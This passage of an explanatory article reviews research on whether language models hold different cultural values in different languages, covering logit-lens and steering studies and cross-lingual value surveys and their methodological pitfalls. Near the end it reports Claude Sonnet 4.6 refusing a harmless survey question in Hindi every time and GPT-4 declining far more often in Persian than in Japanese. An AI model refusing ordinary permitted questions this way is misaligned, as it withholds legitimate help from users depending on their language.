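where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The logit lens does the same calculation early. It takes the list from a middle layer, treats it as if it came from the last one, and shows which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

In one test, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word *fleur* ("flower"), and the model had to supply the Chinese word, 花. The task involved no English. In the first 40 layers of the largest model, the probability was spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English version of the right word was the most probable. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The general pattern was the same with German, French and Russian.

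Wendler and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that Llama 2 represents an idea separately from the language of its output, rather than translating into English and back. Consider a simplified example with only two numbers, where the first represents the idea of a flower and the second represents the language, with higher numbers for Chinese. The list is (2, 0) at the middle layer and (2, 2) at the last layer, so only the language changes.

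| Word | Stored numbers | Middle-layer score | Middle-layer probability | Last-layer score | Last-layer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (2, −1) | 4 | 88% | 2 | 2% |
| 花 | (1, 2) | 2 | 12% | 6 | 98% |
| stone | (−1, −1) | −2 | under 1% | −4 | under 1% |

The language number at the middle layer is 0, so the list represents the idea of a flower without specifying a language. The lens can only output a word from the vocabulary, and it outputs "flower" because the English word has the larger number for the idea and is therefore the nearest.

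In the real model, most of the list of numbers in the middle layers had little to do with the next word. The team measured its alignment with the vocabulary at around 20% until about layer 70, after which it rose to 30%. The rest may represent the context or the language of the prompt, which the lens can't show. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model works with concepts "biased toward English" rather than with English words. They leave open whether this bias affects the model's behaviour.

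### Do models think in English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that English plays a stronger role. They had four models write whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared first.

| Model | Languages its developer trained it on | Mandarin words that appeared first in English |
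|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

Nouns and verbs often appeared first in English, but in Llama and Aya, small grammatical words seldom did. The share of words appearing first in English falls as the number of languages rises, which fits the idea that more varied training text makes a model less dependent on English. But the four models come from different developers and also differ in size and design. Mixtral had a much higher share than Llama, although both were trained on plenty of French and German text.

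Schut and colleagues also changed the models' internal numbers, which gives better evidence than only reading them. In a technique called steering, they subtracted the numbers for one word, such as "hate", from those for another, such as "love", and added the difference while the model was writing to push it towards the second word. Differences calculated from English words worked better than ones calculated from the language of the sentence, even when that language was French or Mandarin. English therefore has some causal role in which words these models choose. The researchers tested only whether a target word appeared in the sentence, not whether the sentence expressed an English attitude.

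In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found something in between. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by building an approximate copy of it from "features", internal units that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a mention of size. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 multilingual features they identified, 20 were active in all three languages.

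The researchers tested this by swapping features. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. When they swapped "small" for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". When they swapped the features that identify the language, it gave the same answer in another language. The model therefore seems to represent language and meaning partly separately.

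English still had an advantage. The shared features for "large" were often connected more directly to the English word than to the French or Chinese one, and Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

None of these teams changed the share of English in the training text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, did. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the English share from 90% down to an equal 20%, and trained one more with no English at all. For each internal feature, they measured how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

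*H* = −Σ *p* log *p* / log 5

where *p* is each language's share of the feature's activity. A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. One that responds equally to two of the five scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end, whatever the share of English, even in the model trained without any. A shared middle region can therefore form without English or any other dominant language. This weakens the case for an English anchor that Havaldar and colleagues made in their emotion-word study. Harrasse and colleagues accept that a mostly English model may still lean towards English within the shared region. Their models are also tiny by current standards, and probably too small to answer a values survey sensibly.

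### Why English-like concepts need not mean English values

A model can give different answers in different languages even if its representation of a concept is the same in all of them and closest to the English word. For example, it could answer in Korean that obedience matters a great deal and in English that it matters little, because the model also represents the language of the prompt, which can affect its answer.

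These experiments used words such as "flower", "water" and "small", which wouldn't reveal cultural values because English and Chinese speakers largely agree on what they mean.

The state media experiment provides the most direct evidence. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2, the model family whose middle layers looked English to Wendler and colleagues. Extra Chinese text still made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government. English-like middle layers evidently did not prevent the model from learning an attitude from another language. They may make some English attitudes more likely to carry over, but testing this would require changing the middle layers and then measuring opinions.

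### Local knowledge that a model has but does not use

A model may give an American answer in another language even when it can produce the local one. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it gave the correct answer, green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, tested seven models for this problem in Turkish, Russian, French, Bengali and English.

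Their questions each offered an American answer and a local one. For example, a model had to say whether George or Sergey was a common name "here". The researchers asked each question with and without a country label, such as "I live in Turkey". Models did better with an English question and a label than with a question in the local language and no label, usually by more than 10 points. The gap was 35 points for the smaller version of Gemma 2 and 22 for the larger one. It reached 68 points in Bengali for a version of Aya, a model designed to be multilingual. This comparison changes both the language and the label, so some of the gap may come from poor skill in the local language.

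The team then tried steering the smaller Gemma model. They took its internal numbers for prompts with a country label, subtracted those for the same prompts without one, and added the difference while the model answered an unlabelled question. They also tried adding the average of the other countries' differences instead. The table gives the share of answers that suited the country.

| Country | Language only | Steered with other countries' average | Steered with the country's own difference | Country named |
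|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.7% | 88.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 63.8% | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 69.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 91.3% |
| United States | 59.9% | 66.4% | 74.3% | 89.5% |

Guessing between two options would give 50%, so language alone helped very little. Naming the country made most answers correct, so the model had learned the local facts during training. It needs to use those facts when someone writes in Turkish, and more text about Turkey would not necessarily make it do so.

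The American row is surprising because, without a label, the model did no better at choosing American answers in English than at choosing French answers in French. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that English is so widely used that it doesn't point clearly to any one country. The result counts against the idea that a model treats everyone as an American unless told otherwise, at least for names and cities.

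Like a country label, a local word in the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, can draw out local knowledge. Adding one greatly reduced the gap. Real users often mention such things, so they may get better local answers than the bare test questions suggest. Naming the country, however, made the models' short stories more alike and more stereotyped, according to another model that judged them. Steering caused less of both problems but produced fewer correct answers.

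Language models can answer questions about a place less accurately in the local language than in English. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen, 2026) tested a small version of Llama 3.1 on everyday life in 16 countries and regions. Outside Britain and the United States, the model scored higher in the local language than in English only for Spain, Mexico and South Korea. On questions about Ethiopia, it scored 40.7% in English and 4.2% in Amharic.

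## Changing only the language of the question

Researchers can count a model's mistakes to check whether it answers questions about Ethiopia less accurately in Amharic than in English. Questions about values have no answer key, so researchers ask the same model the same question in different languages and compare its answers.

*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) describes two hypotheses about what such a test might find. Under the polyglot hypothesis, a model is like one person who speaks many languages and has the same opinions in all of them. If it agrees in English that work is a duty towards society, it will also agree in German. Under the multitude hypothesis, a model is like many people who speak one language each and disagree with one another, so it may agree with the statement in English but not in German.

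A model's answers could change from language to language in ways unrelated to what the speakers of each language believe, so a model questioned in German would not necessarily answer like a typical German.

### GPT and ERNIE in English and Chinese

The best-known evidence that a model's behavior can change with the language of the question comes from *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*, which Lu, Song and Zhang published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025. They gave the same psychological tests in English and Chinese to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran each test 100 times in each language and reset the model between runs, according to Dolan's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (2026).

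The tests covered two contrasts that psychologists often draw between Americans and Chinese people. One is social orientation. People with an independent orientation put their own goals and opinions first, while people with an interdependent orientation give more weight to harmony and shared norms. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) gives the example of a meeting, where an independent person might voice an opinion that challenges the others and an interdependent person might hold back. In one test item, quoted in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, the models rated the statement "Individuals should stick with the group even through difficulties." In another, they chose the pair of circles that best showed how close a person is to relatives or colleagues, and both models chose circles with more overlap when prompted in Chinese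 than in English.

The other contrast is between analytic and holistic thinking. Analytic thinkers consider things apart from their context, rely on formal logic and attribute behaviour to a person's character. Holistic thinkers pay more attention to context, trust intuition more and attribute behaviour to the situation. In one item, the models judged the argument that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and everything made of plants is healthy. The argument is logically valid, but its conclusion is absurd. The models were more likely to accept its logic in English than in Chinese.

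That item has a correct answer, so a model that understood the Chinese instructions less well might produce the same result without any difference in thinking style. This explanation is less likely because ERNIE showed the same pattern as GPT-4, and a Chinese company's model should understand Chinese well.

Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Such effect sizes usually divide the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual answers, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In a study of people, the spread reflects differences between individuals, but with a single model it reflects only random variation between runs, which can be very small. If a model averages 5.0 in English and 5.3 in Chinese on a seven-point scale, and its runs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the effect size is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, which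 is large. The same gap between two groups of people with a standard deviation of 1.2 would give 0.25, which is small. A large effect therefore shows that language reliably changes the model's answer, but the change may still be slight.

The advertising test is easier to interpret because the models had to choose between two slogans for an insurance company: "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance." and "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance." GPT-4 leaned towards the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English. A company that consulted it in both languages could have received opposite recommendations.

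Lu, Song and Zhang also tried naming a country in an English prompt. When they told the models, "You are an average person born and living in China", the answers became more interdependent and holistic, much like the answers to Chinese prompts.

The researchers compared answers in two languages, having predicted the direction of the difference from earlier work on people. The results support the idea that GPT-4 and ERNIE answered differently in Chinese, and in the predicted direction. They don't show how close the Chinese answers came to those of Chinese people.

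### Do the answers move towards local opinion?

*LLMs and Cultural Values*, by Ayla Rigouts Terryn and Bram Bulté, put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages. It measured how much the answers varied between countries by dividing the standard deviation by the average. On the World Values Survey questions, this variation was 0.21 for people, 0.16 for models that answered in each country's language without a country label, and 0.18 for models that answered in English with one. On the Hofstede questions, changing the language produced more variation (0.21) than adding the label did (0.15). Changing the language therefore moved the answers about as much as naming the country.

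However, the answers moved in different directions. For each question, the researchers correlated the models' answers for the 11 countries with the average answers of people who live there. The table shows these correlations averaged over all questions and models.

| Prompt | World Values Survey questions | Hofstede dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, country named | 0.38 | 0.28 |
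| English, country named | 0.44 | 0.53 |

With only 11 countries, any one of these correlations is unreliable, but the order of the three rows was the same for all ten models on both questionnaires. Most of the variation that language introduced was largely unrelated to the differences between real populations. Using the local language may even have hidden some of what the models had learned, since naming the country worked less well in that language than in English.

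Assigning a model a nationality has its own problem, because the model may exaggerate. When told to answer as a Dutch person and think of an ideal job, Google's Gemini mentioned organising bike tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama, in the role of a Russian, several times began with "Comrade, my answer is…". A model can still get a good score when its answers are too extreme, because the correlation depends only on the order and relative spacing of the countries.

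The researchers therefore also compared the models' answers to 23 questions with each population's answers, to see whose overall set of opinions the models expressed. Across the 11 languages, the answers matched German opinion best on average (0.75), followed by American (0.73), Dutch (0.71) and Japanese (0.68). Brazil came next at 0.35, and India was last at 0.10. The next table shows how well the answers matched local opinion and German opinion for six of the countries.

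| Country | Local people, local language | Germans, local language | Local people, English with label | Germans, English with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Brazil | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Iran | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Japan | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

In every one of these languages, the models' opinions were more like those of Germans than those of local people. Naming the country reversed this only for Egypt, and it slightly worsened the match for India. Even the Egyptian result is less impressive than it looks. With the Egyptian label, the answers resembled Iranian opinion (0.67) more than Egyptian opinion (0.48), as though the models had a general idea of a Muslim country and not much idea of Egypt. (The survey left out four of the 23 questions in Egypt,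 so that comparison rests on fewer answers.)

The Russian results are perhaps the clearest evidence against the idea that models answer in each language as a typical local speaker would. The models' answers in Russian correlated with Russian opinion at 0.23, while their answers in Hindi correlated with it at 0.41. Of the 11 languages, only German matched Russian opinion less closely than Russian did.

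Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found much the same with far more languages and one small model, GPT-4o mini. They used 13 questions about whether an action, such as cheating on taxes or having an abortion, is ever justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For each country, the model answered in every language the surveys had used there. Where there were several, the researchers weighted the answers by each language's share of the questionnaires, so Switzerland's score was about 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

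GPT-4o mini's answers varied a good deal between languages, but they matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they do in the surveys. Some of this similarity comes from the method. The English questionnaire accounted for all of Australia's score and 86% of Kenya's, so the two scores would be similar whatever Kenyans think, and 12 countries and territories had identical scores because all of their questionnaires were in Spanish. However, a real user in Nairobi who writes in English without mentioning Kenya would also get much the same answers as an Australian.

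### American values in Dutch but not in Portuguese

All of these tests ask a model for its own answer or for that of one imaginary person. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) instead told six models to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to report what each one said. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and named no country. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the six models, then labelled each imaginary reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with the share in real surveys.

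The researchers chose Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country and makes up little of the training text. A model's imaginary Danes should resemble real Danes if the model learns its values from the text in each language, but Americans if its values come mostly from fine-tuning in English.

The results did not support either explanation consistently. In Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than they matched Dutch people. In Danish, three leaned towards American values, and in Portuguese, none did. In English, all six matched Americans better than they matched the combined opinion of the countries where English is a native language. An English speaker outside the United States may therefore also get answers that suit Americans better.

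Rystrøm and colleagues also tested whether models that are better at a language express its speakers' values better. Among Google's Gemma models, which differed mainly in size, the more skilled models matched speakers' values more closely in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched less closely. Poor language skill may limit how well a small model reflects local values, but improving that skill evidently does not ensure a closer match.

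A model's consistency was a better predictor of its match with local opinion than its language skill was. When the researchers asked about the same topic repeatedly, the models' answers varied more than those from repeated samples of real respondents. An unstable model can't match any population closely, and even the best matches reached only about 0.4.

### Which opinions change with the language

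An average over many questions can hide that a model gives the same answers in every language on some subjects and different answers on others. Labat and colleagues looked for this with questions from the European Values Study, a survey similar to the World Values Survey. Its organisers had used human translators and had already asked the questions in real interviews. The researchers matched 142 questions across Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and tested models on 24 that offer five answers.

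Models often change their answer when a researcher reorders the options. The team therefore asked each question with its options in all 120 possible orders, labelled with either letters or numbers, and with three different endings to the prompt. Across eight languages, this made 120 × 2 × 3 × 8 = 5,760 prompts per question for each model. Only seven of more than thirty models, all of them fine-tuned, gave the same answer often enough to be worth studying further.

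The team then measured how much the language of a question tells us about the answer. This requires a measure of uncertainty called entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of prompts that got a particular answer. The researchers calculated it for all the prompts together and then for each language separately. The difference between the overall figure and the average within languages is called mutual information.

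Suppose a model agrees with a statement in half of all prompts and disagrees in the other half, so the entropy of its answers is 1 bit. If it always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four, knowing the language removes all uncertainty about the answer, and the mutual information between language and answer is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If it agrees half the time in every language, knowing the language doesn't help, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. A simple count of answers would look the same in both cases, even though the answers depend on the language only in the first.

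After the researchers grouped the answers into agree, neutral and disagree, the mutual information between language and answer averaged between 0.19 and 0.35 bits, depending on the model, so knowing the language removed roughly a sixth to a third of the uncertainty about the answer. The order of the options had a comparable effect in bits, though there were 120 orders and only eight languages. Language influenced the seven models' answers, but much of the variation came from details of the prompt that no human respondent would care about.

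Language influenced the answers to some statements much more than others. The table shows the four statements with the most mutual information and four with very little. For each statement, it counts each model's most frequent answer in each language, for a total of 56 answers (7 × 8).

| Statement, shortened | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Average mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You need a job to develop your talents fully | 31 | 16 | 9 | 0.56 |
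| Caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 34 | 12 | 10 | 0.43 |
| Work should always come first, even if it means less spare time | 12 | 12 | 32 | 0.39 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 8 | 18 | 30 | 0.38 |
| There are more important things to do than protect the environment | 0 | 2 | 54 | 0.16 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 55 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
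| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 55 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce | 0 | 0 | 56 | 0.12 |

The models' answers varied much more between languages on work and family duty than on discrimination and the environment. On the statement about jobs and talents, language accounted for about two fifths of the uncertainty in the answers. The larger version of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, agreed with the statement in three languages, was neutral in four and disagreed in one.

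Labat and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning causes the agreement. Developers train models to avoid harmful answers, and their guidelines often cover discrimination and sometimes damage to the environment. The guidelines are less likely to cover whether work should come before leisure, so the answers to such questions may depend more on what the model learned from each language's text.

This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because the models' answers before fine-tuning were too erratic to show whether the differences between languages already existed. On the ten questions that every model answered, language carried only 0.015 bits of information about the answers of the largest Llama 3.1 model before fine-tuning, and 0.244 bits afterwards. This increase doesn't show that fine-tuning created the differences, because the order of the options carried 0.93 bits before fine-tuning.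 The untuned model was mostly responding to the layout, which would hide any opinions it had.

Another possibility is that the models agree on equal rights to jobs because Europeans do. *LLMs and Cultural Values* gives some evidence against this as a general explanation, because it found similar uniformity on subjects that divide people sharply. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, its measure of variation was 0.59 for people in different countries and 0.10 for the models' answers in different languages. On abortion, it was 0.45 for people and 0.07 for the models. The measure divides by the average answer, which makes the variation look smaller for the models because they nearly always rated homosexuality as highly justifiable, but that explains only part of the gap. On suicide, by contrast, the models varied almost as much (0.47) as people did (0.49).

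Vicario and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini's answers depended on the subject. It condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging in almost every language, more strictly than people do. Its answers about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex stayed within a narrow range close to Western opinion. People mostly reject political violence everywhere, but the model's answers about it varied more than theirs. This doesn't fit the fine-tuning explanation very well, since developers presumably don't want models to approve of political violence in any language. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on how violent an act the model takes the phrase to mean.

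The most recent models in these tests appear in *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a short forum post. It asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company to score topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society", 20 times in each of four languages. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were fairly stable across languages. Homosexuality, abortion and premarital sex generally scored lower in Arabic than in the other languages, while Islam, Christianity and religion in general scored higher.

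The Arabic scores for homosexuality seem to conflict with the uniform answers in the larger study, which also included Arabic, but the studies used different models and asked different questions. A model could rate homosexuality as entirely justifiable in every language and still vary by language in how "important" for society it rates it. Chinese prompts also produced relatively high scores for homosexuality from both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which is hard to explain as an imitation of Chinese public opinion.

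The two larger models varied more between languages, with average standard deviations of 6.0 and 6.9 points, compared with 4.2 for each of the two smaller models. The difference was not statistically significant, so it's too early to say that language matters more as models improve, but the results suggest that the effect has not disappeared.

One of the smaller models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave most topics between 60 and 70 points in the other languages but refused to answer in Hindi all 20 times. Willingness to answer can evidently depend on language too. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found the same with GPT-4, which, when told to reply from the perspective of a human, gave a usable answer 92% of the time in Japanese and 36% in Persian. A researcher who discards the refusals may be comparing a model's opinions on nearly all the subjects in one language with its opinions on only the less sensitive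 ones in another.

### Why some studies find almost no effect

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) tested English and Chinese, as Lu, Song and Zhang did, and found few significant differences. The study collected 281 statements from the debate website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Language models labelled what agreeing with each statement implies on the Hofstede dimensions, and people checked a sample of the labels. The study then asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 in both languages whether they agreed with each statement.

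Switching from English to Chinese made no significant difference for most combinations of model and dimension. Where it did, the scores didn't always move towards those of Chinese people. Chinese people score higher than Americans on power distance, the acceptance of hierarchy, but DeepSeek scored lower in Chinese (−0.43) than in English (−0.22) on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-4.1 did move in the expected direction on long-term orientation, from 0.18 in English to 0.64 in Chinese.

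The paper's main conclusion is that models have the values of the country that developed them. However, its main comparison is between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese, and it uses only the statements on which the two groups disagreed. Both the product and the language change, as they did in the 2017 comparison of Google Assistant with Alisa. Comparing one model in two languages is the fairer test, and it gives much weaker results.

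The type of question probably explains much of the contrast with Lu, Song and Zhang, whose items come from tests that psychologists designed to separate people by social orientation and thinking style. A statement about internships or renewable energy relates only indirectly to such traits, and a model may agree with it for practical reasons that are the same in both languages. Negru and colleagues also had the models give arguments for and against each statement before deciding, which might have made the answers more alike. Models may respond to open-ended requests for advice differently from either kind of test.

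The number of questions also matters. Lu, Song and Zhang collected 100 answers per language to each measure, enough to detect a small but steady shift. Negru and colleagues took the most frequent of five answers to each statement and averaged over the statements. Only 24 statements concerned long-term orientation, so few that a modest shift could easily go undetected. Their finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't mean that the models gave the same answers in both languages.

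Studies also disagree because they measure different things. Lu, Song and Zhang compared answers between languages, so even a small shift counted as an effect if it was consistent. Vicario and colleagues compared answers with local opinion, and the same shift might barely narrow that gap.

Two studies of local fit reached opposite conclusions about Dutch. Rystrøm and colleagues found that most of their models leaned towards American opinion in Dutch, but the Dutch answers in *LLMs and Cultural Values* matched Dutch opinion (0.84) slightly better than American opinion (0.81). The studies used different models and questions, and one asked for imaginary surveys while the other asked for single answers. Dutch and American opinions on these surveys are also so similar that a small change of method could decide which looks closer to a model's answers. Finding that a model's Dutch answers lean towards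 American opinion is therefore less informative than finding that its Arabic answers lean towards German opinion would be.

Translation is a problem for all of these studies, but not to the same degree. Labat and colleagues used wording that survey organisers had prepared for real respondents, and native speakers corrected the prompts for *LLMs and Cultural Values*. Negru and colleagues used Google Translate for the Chinese and had no Chinese speaker check it. A bad translation can create a difference between languages, or hide one by making a statement too vague to disagree with.

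Good translation doesn't fully solve the problem, because models are also sensitive to wording within a single language. In Cao and colleagues' test of ChatGPT, rewording the English prompt about China changed more answers than translating it into Chinese did. To separate the effect of language from the effect of wording, a researcher would need to ask several versions of every question in each language and show that answers differ more between languages than between versions. Labat and colleagues varied the order and layout of their questions thousands of times but kept one wording per language, so the phrasing of a particular translation could have caused some of the differences.

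## Whether survey answers measure a model's values

Many models give substantially different answers when a questionnaire looks slightly different. Most of the roughly thirty models that Labat and colleagues tested changed their answers too often when the order of the options changed. A researcher who reports that a chatbot has Dutch or German values assumes that its answers would stay much the same. Critics of the survey method argue that answers that change this way may reveal more about the questionnaire than about the model.

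### An answer that flips with the order of the options

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They listed the options in one order or the reverse, and asked for either an option's number or its full text. Neither change affects a question's meaning.

One of their examples is "How important is religion in your life?"

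| Number | First order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very important | Not at all important |
| 2 | Rather important | Not very important |
| 3 | Not very important | Rather important |
| 4 | Not at all important | Very important |

Suppose a model tends to answer "2" whatever the question. With "very important" listed first, it rates religion as rather important, and with the options reversed, as not very important. On a scale from 0 for "very important" to 1 for "not at all important", its answer moves from 0.33 to 0.67. Repeating the question with the options in the same order wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would answer "2" every time.

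Khan and colleagues compared such shifts with real differences between countries. The average answers of people in 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114 on the same scale, so the flip in this example is about three times as large. In the actual experiment, the format significantly affected every model's answers, and the average effect often exceeded 0.114.

A common remedy is to reverse the list for half of the samples. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) did this with a small model whose answers differed by about 0.20 between the two orders. Averaging both orders removes the bias towards one end of the list, but the result can still mislead. The model that always answers "2" would average 0.5 and appear moderate, although its answers reflect no view of religion.

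### Cover letters and a missing option

Khan and colleagues also tested the preferences that models reveal through their decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting pairs, such as an individualist version and a collectivist one, and the five models rated them. Asking the models for two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating strongly affected their preference between letters with a long-term or short-term outlook (0.77), but had almost no effect on their preference on power distance (0.015).

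Ratings also changed when the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The hiring manager's prompt described an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which could easily favour a forward-looking letter, so the change of role was not entirely trivial, although the researchers treat it as such.

Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people from one country and people from another, and claimed that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. In their clearest demonstration, Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. With four options, each favouring one side, GPT-4o again ranked the countries unequally. When they added "No preference", it chose that option every time. The ranking evidently depended on the lack of a neutral option. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally, since fine-tuning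 may have taught it to stay neutral on sensitive subjects.

They also told the models to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.9. The test is somewhat unfair because it compares national averages with a model that picks one option per question, as a single person would. An individual Nigerian's answers might also be further from the Nigerian average than the Brazilian average is.

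Khan and colleagues conclude that small choices of method can change a study's findings, so narrow experiments can't support broad claims about a model's culture. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and look for conditions under which their own results fail. They don't claim that surveys of models are fundamentally invalid.

### Noise and signal on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad ran a stricter test with the ten questions of the Inglehart-Welzel map. They tested 12 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine smaller ones that anyone can download, including three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and the Arabic-adapted AceGPT. They asked each question with 30 introductions, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average person" or "a typical individual", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also repeated one version ten times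 to measure chance variation.

For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / *s*₃

Here *s*₁ is the standard deviation of the model's answers across the ten repeats, *s*₂ is the standard deviation across the 30 introductions, and *s*₃ is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. When the Chinese model Yi rated how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10, the figures were 1.48, 1.37 and 1.46, giving a ratio of 1.95. A ratio above 1 fails the test because the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

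Of the 117 combinations for which a ratio could be calculated, 49 failed. GPT-4o failed on six questions out of ten, while the smaller GPT-4o mini failed on two. The questions on abortion and national priorities were the least reliable, and the one on children's qualities was the most.

The ratio is easy to misread because *s*₃ measures differences between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave almost the same answer, even slight noise would make them fail. A failure therefore means that answers to the question don't reliably distinguish the models, though they may still all lean the same way. A model can also pass even if its answers are unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality under 25 of the 29 alternative introductions, but it passed with 0.57 because the models differed so widely on that question.

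Question wording also affected the results. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God", partly to avoid a refusal from AceGPT. When they restored the survey's own wording, "How important is God in your life?", the median ratio for that question fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

Even so, the familiar Western lean appeared in all ten models that had a position on the map. With neutral prompts, GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18), less than half a unit from the reference position of (3.35, 0.50) in the earlier study by Tao and colleagues. But "Western" describes the group only loosely. GPT-4o mini was at (6.05, −1.72), and two of the Qwen models were so far up the secular axis that they didn't fit on the published map.

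### What AceGPT's result can and can't show

If models lean towards the West simply because they learn mostly from English text, further training on Arabic should move a model towards Arab survey answers. Nguyen and Ahmad report that AceGPT, which had this training, did not move that way. Similarly, they note that the Qwen models still landed on the self-expression side despite learning from a great deal of Chinese text.

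The evidence from AceGPT is weak, however. The model refused to answer the question about national pride under all 30 introductions, so it has no valid position on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad filled the gap with a neutral value purely as an illustration, and they do not endorse the result. This put AceGPT at about (0.5, 1.5), near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe and not near any Middle Eastern or North African country. An answer of "very proud" would have moved the model towards traditional values, so the neutral value may account for part of its distance from Middle Eastern and North African countries. AceGPT was also highly erratic, and its ratio of 5.56 on abortion was the worst in the study. Nguyen and Ahmad did not test Llama 2, from which AceGPT was made, so they could not measure how far the Arabic training had moved the model.

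Even a reliable result would be evidence against only the simplest version of the training-data explanation, in which more text from a culture moves all of a model's answers towards that culture. Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, but training on Arabic text could mainly change a model's answers in Arabic. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Chinese state media, its answers changed most in Chinese. AlKhamissi and colleagues questioned AceGPT in both English and Arabic, and its answers matched Egyptians' slightly better in Arabic.

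### Is it the language or the translation?

Translating a question also rewords it, so a model's answers may differ between languages because of the wording alone. For *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), interpreters compared the World Values Survey's official questionnaires in other languages with the English one. They found 20 discrepancies in the version for China, 18 of them missing questions, and reported that some questions in Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, were "not quite right".

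Researchers check translations in several ways. In back-translation, someone who hasn't seen the original translates the foreign version back into English, which should reveal any change in meaning. This would catch an Arabic translation that had changed "casual sex" to sex outside marriage, but a skilled translator may unintentionally fix an awkward sentence when translating it back. Human translation, which Labat and colleagues used, avoids many machine errors but still gives only one version per language. A second, independent translation shows whether a result depends on the first translator's choices.

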